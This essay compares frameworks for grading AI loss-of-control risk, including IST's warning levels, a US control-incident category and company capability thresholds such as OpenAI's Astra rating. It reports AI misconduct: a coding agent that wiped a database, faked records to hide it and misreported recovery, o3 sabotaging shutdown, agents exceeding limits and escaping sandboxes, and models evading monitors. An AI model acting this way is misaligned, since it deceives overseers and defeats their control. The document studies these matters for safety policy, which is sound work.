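Suppose an AI system that manages the electricity grid blacks out the whole United States. Hospitals lose power and people die, but operators switch the system off and restore supply within eight hours. At the Playbook's figure of at least $10,000 per undelivered megawatt-hour, the blackout costs about $35 billion. It scores 72 on both axes, while the email assistant, whose effects nobody stops for years, scores 66. The scale therefore rates a blackout that operators fixed within eight hours as more persistent than a problem that people took years to notice.

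Suppose a program spreads copies of itself across the world's computers, nobody can ever remove them all, and they waste $10 million worth of electricity a year. After a century the total cost is $1 billion, which is still below the boundary, so by cost this is a Deviation. But the Playbook describes Deviations as relatively easy to contain, and this program is impossible to contain. It does not fit the description of Bounded Loss of Control either, because the damage is small. The eight-hour blackout has the opposite problem, because it caused great damage but was easy to contain.

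Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes are not always equivalent, though they consider them nearly so for the 12 scenarios, and they leave cases where the axes diverge to future research. They defend using a single measure by citing evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more than shorter ones. That evidence supports comparisons between events of the same kind, but it does not help to compare a short blackout with a lasting change in people's mental health.

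It would be better to keep the two axes and measure them separately. Severity could be measured by effects on health or wellbeing, which Stix and colleagues suggest as alternatives to money, and persistence by the time people need to stop the harm. One event would rank above another only if it scored at least as high on both axes and higher on at least one. Extinction would still rank at the top. Neither the blackout nor the self-copying program would rank above the other, which seems right because they call for different responses. A government that only wants to know how much to spend on preparation can reasonably use cost alone.

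Separate measurement would also distinguish harm that persists from an AI system that persists. If an AI system released a virus, people could switch the system off, but the pandemic would continue. The self-copying program does little harm, but nobody can stop it. Only the difficulty of stopping the AI system directly measures human oversight. That measure matters most for an account in which oversight fails in stages, and a cost estimate does not provide it.

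### The UN panel's definition

In September 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief examines how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief uses "loss of control" for any situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously.

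Cost and damage are not part of this definition. The self-copying program meets it as soon as nobody can remove the copies, even if they never do serious harm. The Playbook classifies the same program as a Deviation until its cost reaches $1.4 billion. The panel's definition is more useful as a warning, because people can lose control of a system well before it does much damage. But it doesn't distinguish a trivial loss of control from a catastrophic one.

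The phrase "direct, constrain or stop" can also be read in two ways. If people must have lost all three abilities, the agent that wiped the database does not qualify, since its user could still stop it. If losing any one is enough, the agent qualifies, and so does almost every AI system that has ignored an instruction. The EU code's definition has the same ambiguity, and Stix and colleagues reject its broad reading because it would count events that already happen today.

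The Hindustan Times describes the panel's definition as a "practical threshold", a phrase that does not appear in the press release. The panel allows for degrees, since it distinguishes what the 2026 incident shows from "severe loss of control", for which it gives no probability or date. The same newspaper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. The Playbook might label those events differently even if the facts were undisputed, because its classification would first depend on how much damage they caused.

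### The state of vulnerability

In the panel's press release, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio lists three conditions that together could cause people to lose control of an AI system: the system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. The Playbook uses the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which the last two are present without the first. Society is in this state when at least one AI system has, or could get for itself, enough capability, resources and access to cause a Bounded or Strict event once something triggers it. Access means both the system's means of acting on the world, such as an internet connection, and its permission to use them. For example, an AI system might be able to reach a social media site but have permission only to read posts.

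People could create this state by giving a capable system control of something important, perhaps to keep up with a competitor. An AI system could also create it by exploiting security flaws to gain access nobody meant it to have.

Stix and colleagues call the event that sets off the loss of control the catalyst. It can be misalignment, as in Bengio's list, or a plain malfunction. When users asked some early GPT models about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the models explained the word "distribute" instead, because the string was so rare that they had never learned to use it. The error did no harm in a chatbot, but an equally unexpected error in a system with authority over a power grid could do a great deal. Solving the alignment problem would therefore reduce the danger in a state of vulnerability but not remove it.

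This state puts a threshold inside a graded scheme, and Stix and colleagues use the word "threshold" for it. Before society crosses the threshold, a misaligned or faulty AI system can cause a Deviation at worst. Afterwards, the same fault can cause far greater harm. The three degrees rank harms by size, but the harms don't have to occur in that order. The first serious fault after the crossing could cause extinction, so a Bounded event might not come first as a warning of a Strict one.

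The idea resembles Yudkowsky's first critical try, but with a much lower threshold. His argument concerns the first system that could take power from humanity, whereas here a system only has to be able to do $1.4 billion of damage. It need not be especially intelligent if people have given it enough authority. People who gave a system too much access can also reverse the crossing by taking that access back, provided the system could not regain it alone. The Playbook therefore recommends giving an AI system only the access its task requires. An email assistant, for instance, does not need permission to delete messages if it can archive them.

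Stix and colleagues doubt that such restraint will last, because the economic and military rewards for giving AI systems more access will grow. They argue that once society is in a state of vulnerability, a loss of control is very likely eventually, because every deployment risks triggering one unless the probability of a catalyst is exactly zero.

A risk that recurs every year does not always make disaster nearly certain. If the chance of a disaster stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one within a century is 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards 100. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance that a disaster ever happens stays below 2 per cent. The argument therefore needs the risk to stay roughly level or fall slowly. Stix and colleagues have some reason to expect this, since every more capable model and every new use changes the risk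 again. But they also think that good monitoring, testing and emergency plans might keep a dangerous system under control indefinitely, which they call suspension. If suspension can work, a catalyst need not lead to a loss of control.

Maintaining it would be easier if people could tell when the danger was rising. Stix and colleagues warn that people may lose control so gradually that nobody can say when it happened, and that the damage may appear only later. Small incidents might give early warning. A wiped database could be a sign that agents ignore instructions, which would matter more as they gain access to more important systems. It could also be an isolated fault that a backup and tighter permissions would make harmless. The Playbook leaves some questions to later research, including which Deviations are warnings of something worse.

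## The Institute for Security and Technology's five warning levels

Intelligence agencies have long had to work out which small events signal a coming attack. During the Cold War, American analysts listed in advance the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as deploying troops or building up equipment, and then watched for them. They called this method indications and warning. An indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening.

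In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply this method to AI. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and drew mainly on four closed meetings of AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts in 2025. The participants asked whether AI had already produced any warning shots, meaning harmful or alarming events, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. They also asked how to recognise one.

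Unlike a police officer's warning shot, which people nearby usually understand, an AI warning shot is unintentional and its meaning may not be clear. It works only if people notice the event, see that it could be a sign of something worse, and have time to respond. The warning levels are meant to help with the second step, so that policymakers know how seriously to take what researchers and companies are seeing.

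### Seven indicators and six rows

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven kinds of indicator: scheming, deception, manipulation of people, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, goal misgeneralisation, and drift, a gradual weakening of alignment during use. They report that all seven have already appeared in some form.

These indicators are less closely linked to a loss of control than troop movements are to war. An army can hardly invade without moving troops, and past wars show how often such movements come before an attack. AI has no comparable record, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that there is not yet hard evidence of its potential for loss of control. One of their examples of goal misgeneralisation is a chatbot that learns to agree with everyone because users rate agreement highly. Such agreement may have little to do with how people would eventually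 lose control of an AI system, and a plain malfunction might cause a loss of control without any of the seven indicators appearing first.

The levels are based on these indicators, where and how often people observe them, and what effect they have. Level 0 is normal operation, and the five levels above it are warnings.

| Level | Name and colour | Entry rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline, white | no indications in research, testing or real use |
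| 1 | Low, green | indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium, yellow | isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | High, orange | several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in one system or context; or earlier anomalies becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 | Severe, red | widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
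| 5 | Emergency, black | control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective and harm on a large scale; or a system successfully pursuing misaligned aims by itself, with effects that spread through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not specify who should act at each level or what they should do. They expect the scheme to help companies and governments choose proportionate safeguards and agree on responses before a crisis, but they leave specific measures to later publications. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the levels should help policymakers see when to "pause, take stock, and stage a calibrated intervention". But a minister who learned that the world had reached Level 3 would not know from the scheme whether to fund more research or order a company to withdraw a model.

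The scheme also contains a threshold, beyond which people cannot restore an AI system to a safe state without destructive measures. Verma says that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether the situation can be reversed. However, none of the conditions for Level 4 mentions this directly, and an event can meet several of them and still be reversible.

The coding agent that wiped a production database in 2025 is an example. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, it also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They count the case as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case shows three indicators, concealment and measurable harm, which are all conditions for Level 4. But they also call the event isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2.

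The right level depends on how many of the conditions must hold. The first four in the Level 4 row are separated only by semicolons, with no "and" or "or". If any one is enough, a single contained fault puts the world at Level 4. If all four must hold, a system that hid its actions and did great damage would not meet them until similar incidents were widespread.

The lower levels mostly track how far a behaviour has spread, which can rank events in the wrong order. In tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. On its own, that result belongs at Level 1 because it came from an experiment, whereas one deceptive answer to a customer would be Level 2. The World Health Organization's pandemic phases, which IST cites as a model, had a similar weakness. In June 2009 the organisation declared its highest phase for swine flu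 because the virus had spread widely, although most cases were mild. Critics accused it of overreacting, and it replaced the phases in 2013.

Spread also depends on how much people use AI. Suppose companies run a million agents, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of an incident in any week. On average, there will be one incident a week. If companies then run ten million equally safe agents, there will be about ten a week, which could easily turn Level 2 into Level 3. The higher level may be justified because more use means more expected harm, but it would not show that control over each agent was weakening. To determine that, people would need to know the number of incidents per agent or per task.

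Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level currently applies. By their rules it is at least 2, since they report indications in real use. The situation could be worse than the level suggests, because the level depends on what people have observed. Level 0 would apply if systems were safe, but also if nobody was checking them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that deceptive behaviour could go unnoticed for long periods in countries that cannot afford continuous testing. Better concealment would have the same effect in any country.

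### A single category for control incidents

US agencies have since taken a different approach, based on single events. On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" where they would have written "artificial intelligence". The term therefore does not imply that these agents surpass people at everything.

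The central term is "control incident", which means that an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. A control incident does not require harm to anyone outside the organisation. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

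A single category has the advantage that people can apply it quickly and attach actions to it. A company needs to know only what its own agent did, whereas IST's levels require evidence about incidents elsewhere. If the agent's behaviour fits the category, the practices set out what to do next. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the main steps, which are to shut down the affected activity, pause similar agents, preserve the evidence, and verify containment before restarting. The company should also notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, meet its legal duties to report, and share further details with the government voluntarily. The article, written by lawyers, predicts that these practices will become a benchmark for reasonable care.

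Even a yes-or-no category requires a judgement of degree in borderline cases. The examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions, but the $31 that OpenAI's Operator spent on eggs would count only if that amount is "significant". People can also confuse incidents with near misses. In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, and investigators found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, treats this as a near miss. Under the American definition, it was probably a control incident because the agents had already exceeded the limits of their task.

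The category also hides differences between the events inside it. If a company reports ten control incidents one year and ten the next, the total does not show whether the later agents got past more safeguards. The oil-drilling industry has had a similar problem because it usually measures safety by the rate of recordable injuries. In Drilling Contractor's *New metric developed to record the incident severity*, Chris Wright, a safety manager at the drilling company Nabors, complains that treating all incidents equally can mask critical risks. Nabors now gives more serious incidents more weight. NIST, NSA and CISA also ask organisations to score the severity of incidents, but they list severity scores as an area for future work, so each company can choose its own scale until a common one exists.

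The practices also deliberately exclude cases where an attacker tricks an agent into doing damage. They treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the attack does not count as a control incident. This makes sense for finding the cause, since the remedy for an attack may differ from the remedy for misalignment. But TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of a security company, objects that it leaves a blind spot for organisations that could be harmed by deployed agents. The exclusion also makes the category an incomplete measure of human oversight, because an agent that obeys an attacker may be as hard for its operator to stop as a misaligned one.

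### Nuclear accidents and terror alerts

Nuclear regulators solved part of this problem with a scale that records failed safeguards separately from harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 to help officials communicate quickly about accidents. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Assessors consider the effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that contain radiation inside the plant, and the state of the backup safety measures (defence in depth). The worst of the three determines the rating.

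In 1989, a fire at the Vandellòs nuclear plant in Spain disabled several safety systems. It released no radiation, but it is rated 3 because so few safeguards remained to prevent an accident. A scale that measured only harm would rate it near zero. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* is such a scale, so an AI incident in which every safeguard failed but nobody was harmed would count as negligible. Apollo Research's three degrees have the same limitation because they depend on cost.

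The nuclear scale also rates an event no higher than Level 3 if it involves only failed safeguards. Higher levels require an actual release or serious damage inside the plant. This lets the scale record near misses without ranking them alongside disasters. By contrast, an AI system that concealed its actions could arguably reach IST's Level 4 without harming anyone.

Taking the worst rating has an advantage over averaging, which can hide one very serious problem among several mild ones. Cyber Policy Portal describes a US scheme for cyber incidents that has this weakness. Its colours run from white to black, like IST's, but it combines several ratings into a weighted average.

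However, the rating on the nuclear scale lagged behind the accident at Fukushima. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japanese officials gave the accident a provisional rating of 4, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the maximum, on 12 April. The plant had released most of the radiation in March, and the April increase reflected a new official estimate of the amount. The government did not wait for the rating before responding. By the evening of 12 March, it had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave.

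A level for AI could lag even further behind events. Nobody can know that correction is ineffective, as Level 5 requires, until people have tried it and failed, or that incidents are widespread until the companies involved have found and disclosed them. According to TechRadar, Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. By comparison, the Fukushima accident received its final rating within 32 days. Emergency measures should therefore depend on something an operator can see at once, such as an agent that keeps running after an order to stop. The level can be assigned later to tell the public how serious the event was.

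The US terror alert system had the opposite purpose, which was to warn people before an attack. From 2002 it used five colours, from green for a low risk to red for a severe one, but in nine years the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. The alert reached red once, in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain. A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that the public was at best indifferent to it and at worst distrustful of it. When the government abandoned the colours in 2011, the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, said that they had given people little practical information. People could not learn from a yellow alert what the threat was, where it was, or what to do about it.

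Who chose the colour also mattered. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, later wrote that other cabinet members had urged him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election, and that he wondered whether the reason was political. IST has not named a body that would set the AI level, and companies or governments could have commercial or political reasons to prefer one colour to another.

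The replacement system dropped the permanent colour levels, which had given a constant warning. Officials were to issue an alert only for a credible threat, describe the threat and the recommended precautions, and give an expiry date. But the threshold for an alert was so high that by December 2015 they had never issued one. The department then added a lower category, the bulletin, for general developments that did not meet that threshold.

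### When warnings become routine

IST's levels could lose their effect, as the colour-coded warnings did. If companies run enough agents, isolated incidents will occur almost every week, and the level may never fall below 2. People who hear the same warning for years without seeing a disaster have some reason to pay less attention to it.

This can happen to professionals as well as to the public. In the spring of 1973, Israel called up some of its forces in response to Egyptian preparations for war, at considerable cost, and no attack came. Egypt kept holding exercises near the Suez Canal. When its troops gathered there again that autumn, Israeli intelligence took the movements for another exercise until almost the last moment, and on 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked. The analysts had watched the right indicators but had seen them too often without a war. Frequent minor AI incidents could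 have the same effect without an AI system planning it.

Aviation suggests that people need not ignore frequent warnings. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system, run by NASA, for pilots and controllers to report such events.

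They have since sent it well over a million reports. This volume does not wear out the public, because nobody asks passengers to be more vigilant. Specialists read the reports and tell the people who can correct the problem, perhaps by redrawing a confusing chart. So the number of warnings seems to matter less than whether each one reaches somebody who can act on it. Eurasia Review proposes a similar shared record for AI, which would describe the agent's task, the limit it crossed, how people contained it and the effects. Other companies could then learn from a near miss without repeating it.

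Near misses do not help if people treat them as proof that a system is safe. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after several earlier flights. Because the shuttle returned safely each time, managers gradually came to accept the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. NASA had the reports and the authority to stop flying, but no rule requiring it to stop at a certain amount of damage. IST's levels have the same gap unless someone is required to act when the level rises.

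The comparison also fails if minor and major events have different causes. ISN, a company that sells safety services to employers, analyzed more than 178,000 workplace injuries, according to the trade magazine Contractor. Overall injury rates had fallen, but serious injuries and deaths had not followed the same trend. ISN has a commercial interest in this finding, but it is plausible, because measures that prevent cut fingers may do nothing to prevent falls from a height. In AI, better permissions might reduce the number of incidents by stopping agents from carelessly deleting databases, but have no effect on the worst risk, a system that behaves well until it has a chance to take power.

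A further difficulty is that a model trained to stop misbehaving may learn to avoid detection instead. Aviation does not have this problem, because correcting a misleading chart does not make the next pilot's error harder to see. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which safety training sometimes taught deceptive models to recognise tests and hide unsafe behaviour more effectively. Under the October practices, according to National Law Review, developers should recover from an incident during training in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect in future.

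## Capability levels in the AI companies' safety frameworks

Unlike IST's scheme, the largest AI developers' safety policies tie actions to levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, lists twelve developers that have published such policies. The policies share the idea of a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Each policy sets a series of these thresholds. Crossing one, unlike reaching Vinge's singularity, is not supposed to make earlier evidence worthless, because the developer expects to keep testing and adding safeguards afterward.

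### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical model creates a new one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That dollar threshold is far above the $1.4 billion at which Apollo Research's middle degree begins.

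| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | helps people with basic training to create known threats | helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with no human help |
| Cybersecurity | automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
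| AI self-improvement | helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | does research better than any human scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Under its safety framework, OpenAI must not release a High-capability model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical-capability model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

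The first version of the framework, from 2023, also had Low and Medium levels. OpenAI removed them because no decision depended on them. An online essay, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the four levels had helped people compare models and think about how dangerous the next step would be. The loss matters most near the top, since a High rating covers both a model that has just reached that level and one about to become Critical.

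These levels measure capability, so two models that are equally good at hacking get the same rating even if one ignores its limits and the other never does. OpenAI can later cite a model's alignment as one reason to consider its risk acceptable. Cybersecurity is the only area where a High rating calls for safeguards against a misaligned model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, raises this as a concern. OpenAI studies two misaligned tendencies, deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards, but it has not set levels for them.

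A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to satisfy California and EU law. It has three tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it to. A Tier 2 model can reliably escape detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model works alone for long periods, outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control.

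Despite their name, these tiers also describe what a model could do, and they do not show whether anyone has lost control of it. A clumsy model that constantly disobeyed would stay in Tier 1, while a capable model that always obeyed could be in Tier 3. This is a reasonable way to plan, because the better a model is at hiding its misalignment, the more harm it could do before anyone noticed.

### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

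Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has five critical capability levels. Three concern misuse for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

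Each level has a recommended security standard to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The standard is higher for the two research levels than for the misuse levels, and highest for full automation, because a thief with such a model could quickly build much stronger ones.

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked" levels, for significant but not severe harm. One of them comes closer than any other level in the framework to measuring human oversight. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had two exploratory levels for instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps serve a goal. A model reached the first level if it understood its situation well enough, and was stealthy enough, that without added safeguards Google DeepMind could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It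 reached the second if the company could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's output and written reasoning. Google DeepMind suggested automated monitoring for the first level and was still researching what to do about the second.

Version 3.1 keeps the first level as a tracked level, with almost the same wording. Google DeepMind must now regularly assess the risk from any model that reaches it, including the risk from the company's own use of the model, whereas the earlier version was only illustrative. The framework no longer includes the second level, which marked the point at which monitoring stops working, although reaching that point would itself be a failure of oversight.

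The phrase "cannot rule out" also makes the entry rule depend on the evaluators. A better test for stealth might let them rule out a danger that they could not rule out before, so a model could drop below the level without changing.

### Astra's path from High to Critical

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it would treat as High under its cybersecurity levels. According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*, OpenAI also began a pilot to give trusted users access for security work.

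Critics soon claimed that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against misalignment that a High rating required. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that these safeguards were needed only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The framework uses that phrase to describe the risk, but its list of required safeguards has no such condition. The critics' reading is therefore more straightforward, though OpenAI's is possible. Long-range autonomy also has no numerical threshold, so OpenAI had to judge for itself whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the condition.

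On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act as an agent.

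Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

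On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to receive that rating. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI still judged its safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced hacking abilities restricted at first to a small group of testers. It had already restarted the large training run on 28 August.

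OpenAI reported test results for both dangers it had to guard against. To test for misuse, it tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten such tricks on Astra would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which is why OpenAI also monitors accounts and conversations.

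To measure misalignment, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, unless the model recognised that it was being tested.

### Whether the levels bind

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the framework, but it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still planning an update. By then it had paused parts of the work on Astra and continued others under stricter controls.

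Whether this broke the rule depends on whether a model counts as Critical when OpenAI merely cannot rule it out, and whether the controls that OpenAI announced on 7 August amounted to the missing standard. On the first question, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating such models as Critical as a precaution, which suggests that the rule applied from that day. On the second, OpenAI could argue that the controls were the standard. But a standard that a company writes after its model has reached the level is a weak constraint, because the company can set it at whatever it is able to meet.

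Google DeepMind reserves the right to choose specific safeguards once a model reaches a capability level, since it cannot always anticipate what future models will need. That is a good reason, but it means that the company must make a decision at each level without having committed in advance to what it will decide. The company also makes that decision itself. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

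Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The company pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge and relied instead on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

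The other two companies also make allowances for competitors. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards, as long as doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and it remains more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when it decides whether to release a model.

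These allowances make more sense for misuse than for misalignment. If criminals can already get hacking help from one company's model, a second company may not prevent many attacks by refusing to help them. But a misaligned model adds a danger of its own, however many others exist. If each of two such models independently had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10 per cent.

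A company can slow down without having pledged to. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

A company can also pause work on its models without one reaching a new capability level. OpenAI attributed its August pauses partly to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was due to the Critical rating. A later pause was unrelated to any new level. On 20 September, a model in training got past the barriers that kept it off the internet, and OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

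In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was also holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's safety standards. The Wall Street Journal had reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. In both cases OpenAI seems to have responded to its models' behaviour, which its capability levels do not measure.

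The November document adds a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also disclosed that a central control can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of staff giving the order. This figure measures human oversight directly, though only for cases where someone has noticed a problem.

### Approximate continuity

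A capability level gives warning only if developers can see a model approaching it. This relies on an assumption that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan for Google DeepMind's safety research, calls "approximate continuity". The assumption is that AI's general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually.

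The assumption doesn't limit how much progress can happen in a month. If AI took over much of AI research, a year's progress might take only weeks, but it would still be continuous if each model were only somewhat better than the one before. Shah and colleagues consider such acceleration plausible and accept that it could leave people very little time to react. If it happens, they expect AI to do more of the safety work.

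If AI capabilities improve without sudden jumps, researchers can test their methods on each new model and discover mistaken assumptions before the stakes get much higher. They also need to plan only for the next few steps. Shah and colleagues limit their plan to systems as good as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave superintelligence for later. They concede that going in one step from today's chatbots to an AI that made all human work obsolete would very likely cause some major problem that nobody had foreseen.

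Developers partly control whether AI abilities grow gradually, because the continuity assumption depends on gradual increases in inputs. A company that trained its next model with a hundred times as much computing power might get a huge jump in ability without contradicting the assumption. By contrast, OpenAI ran smaller training experiments in August to test its safeguards while its largest run was on hold.

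The assumption is weaker in one respect, because it concerns general ability, whereas the companies' levels concern specific abilities, which can rise much faster. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and fails if any of them fails. A model that completes each step 70 per cent of the time will succeed in about 3 per cent of attacks. If its reliability at each step rises to 90 per cent, it will succeed in about 35 per cent. This moderate improvement makes the attack about twelve times as likely to succeed, and a developer who tested only complete attacks would have had little warning.

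OpenAI's latest proposal for shared limits on AI would require every company to prove that it has adequate safeguards before its models cross an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom. OpenAI would define these levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Perplexity tends to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power, so a company could predict when its models would reach a limit. But the company could not tell from perplexity when a model had become able to complete a ten-step attack. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that scores are hard to compare between companies.

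### Safety margins and skipped levels

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company must work out how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response. The alert is meant to catch models that would otherwise pass the critical level before the next round of tests. Whether it does depends on how fast capability grows, how often the company tests, and how far the alert threshold is below the critical level.

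Suppose that capability doubles every four months and a company tests its models every three. (The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, in 2024, aimed for tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold increase in effective computing power.) Capability then grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, between tests. Suppose also that the critical level is 100 and the alert threshold is 67, so the critical level is 1.5 times the alert threshold. A model that scores 65 does not set off the alert, but by the next test it scores about 109, having passed both levels between tests.

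To prevent this, the margin has to be at least as large as the growth between tests:

| Capability doubles every | Growth between tests three months apart | Growth between monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 2 times |

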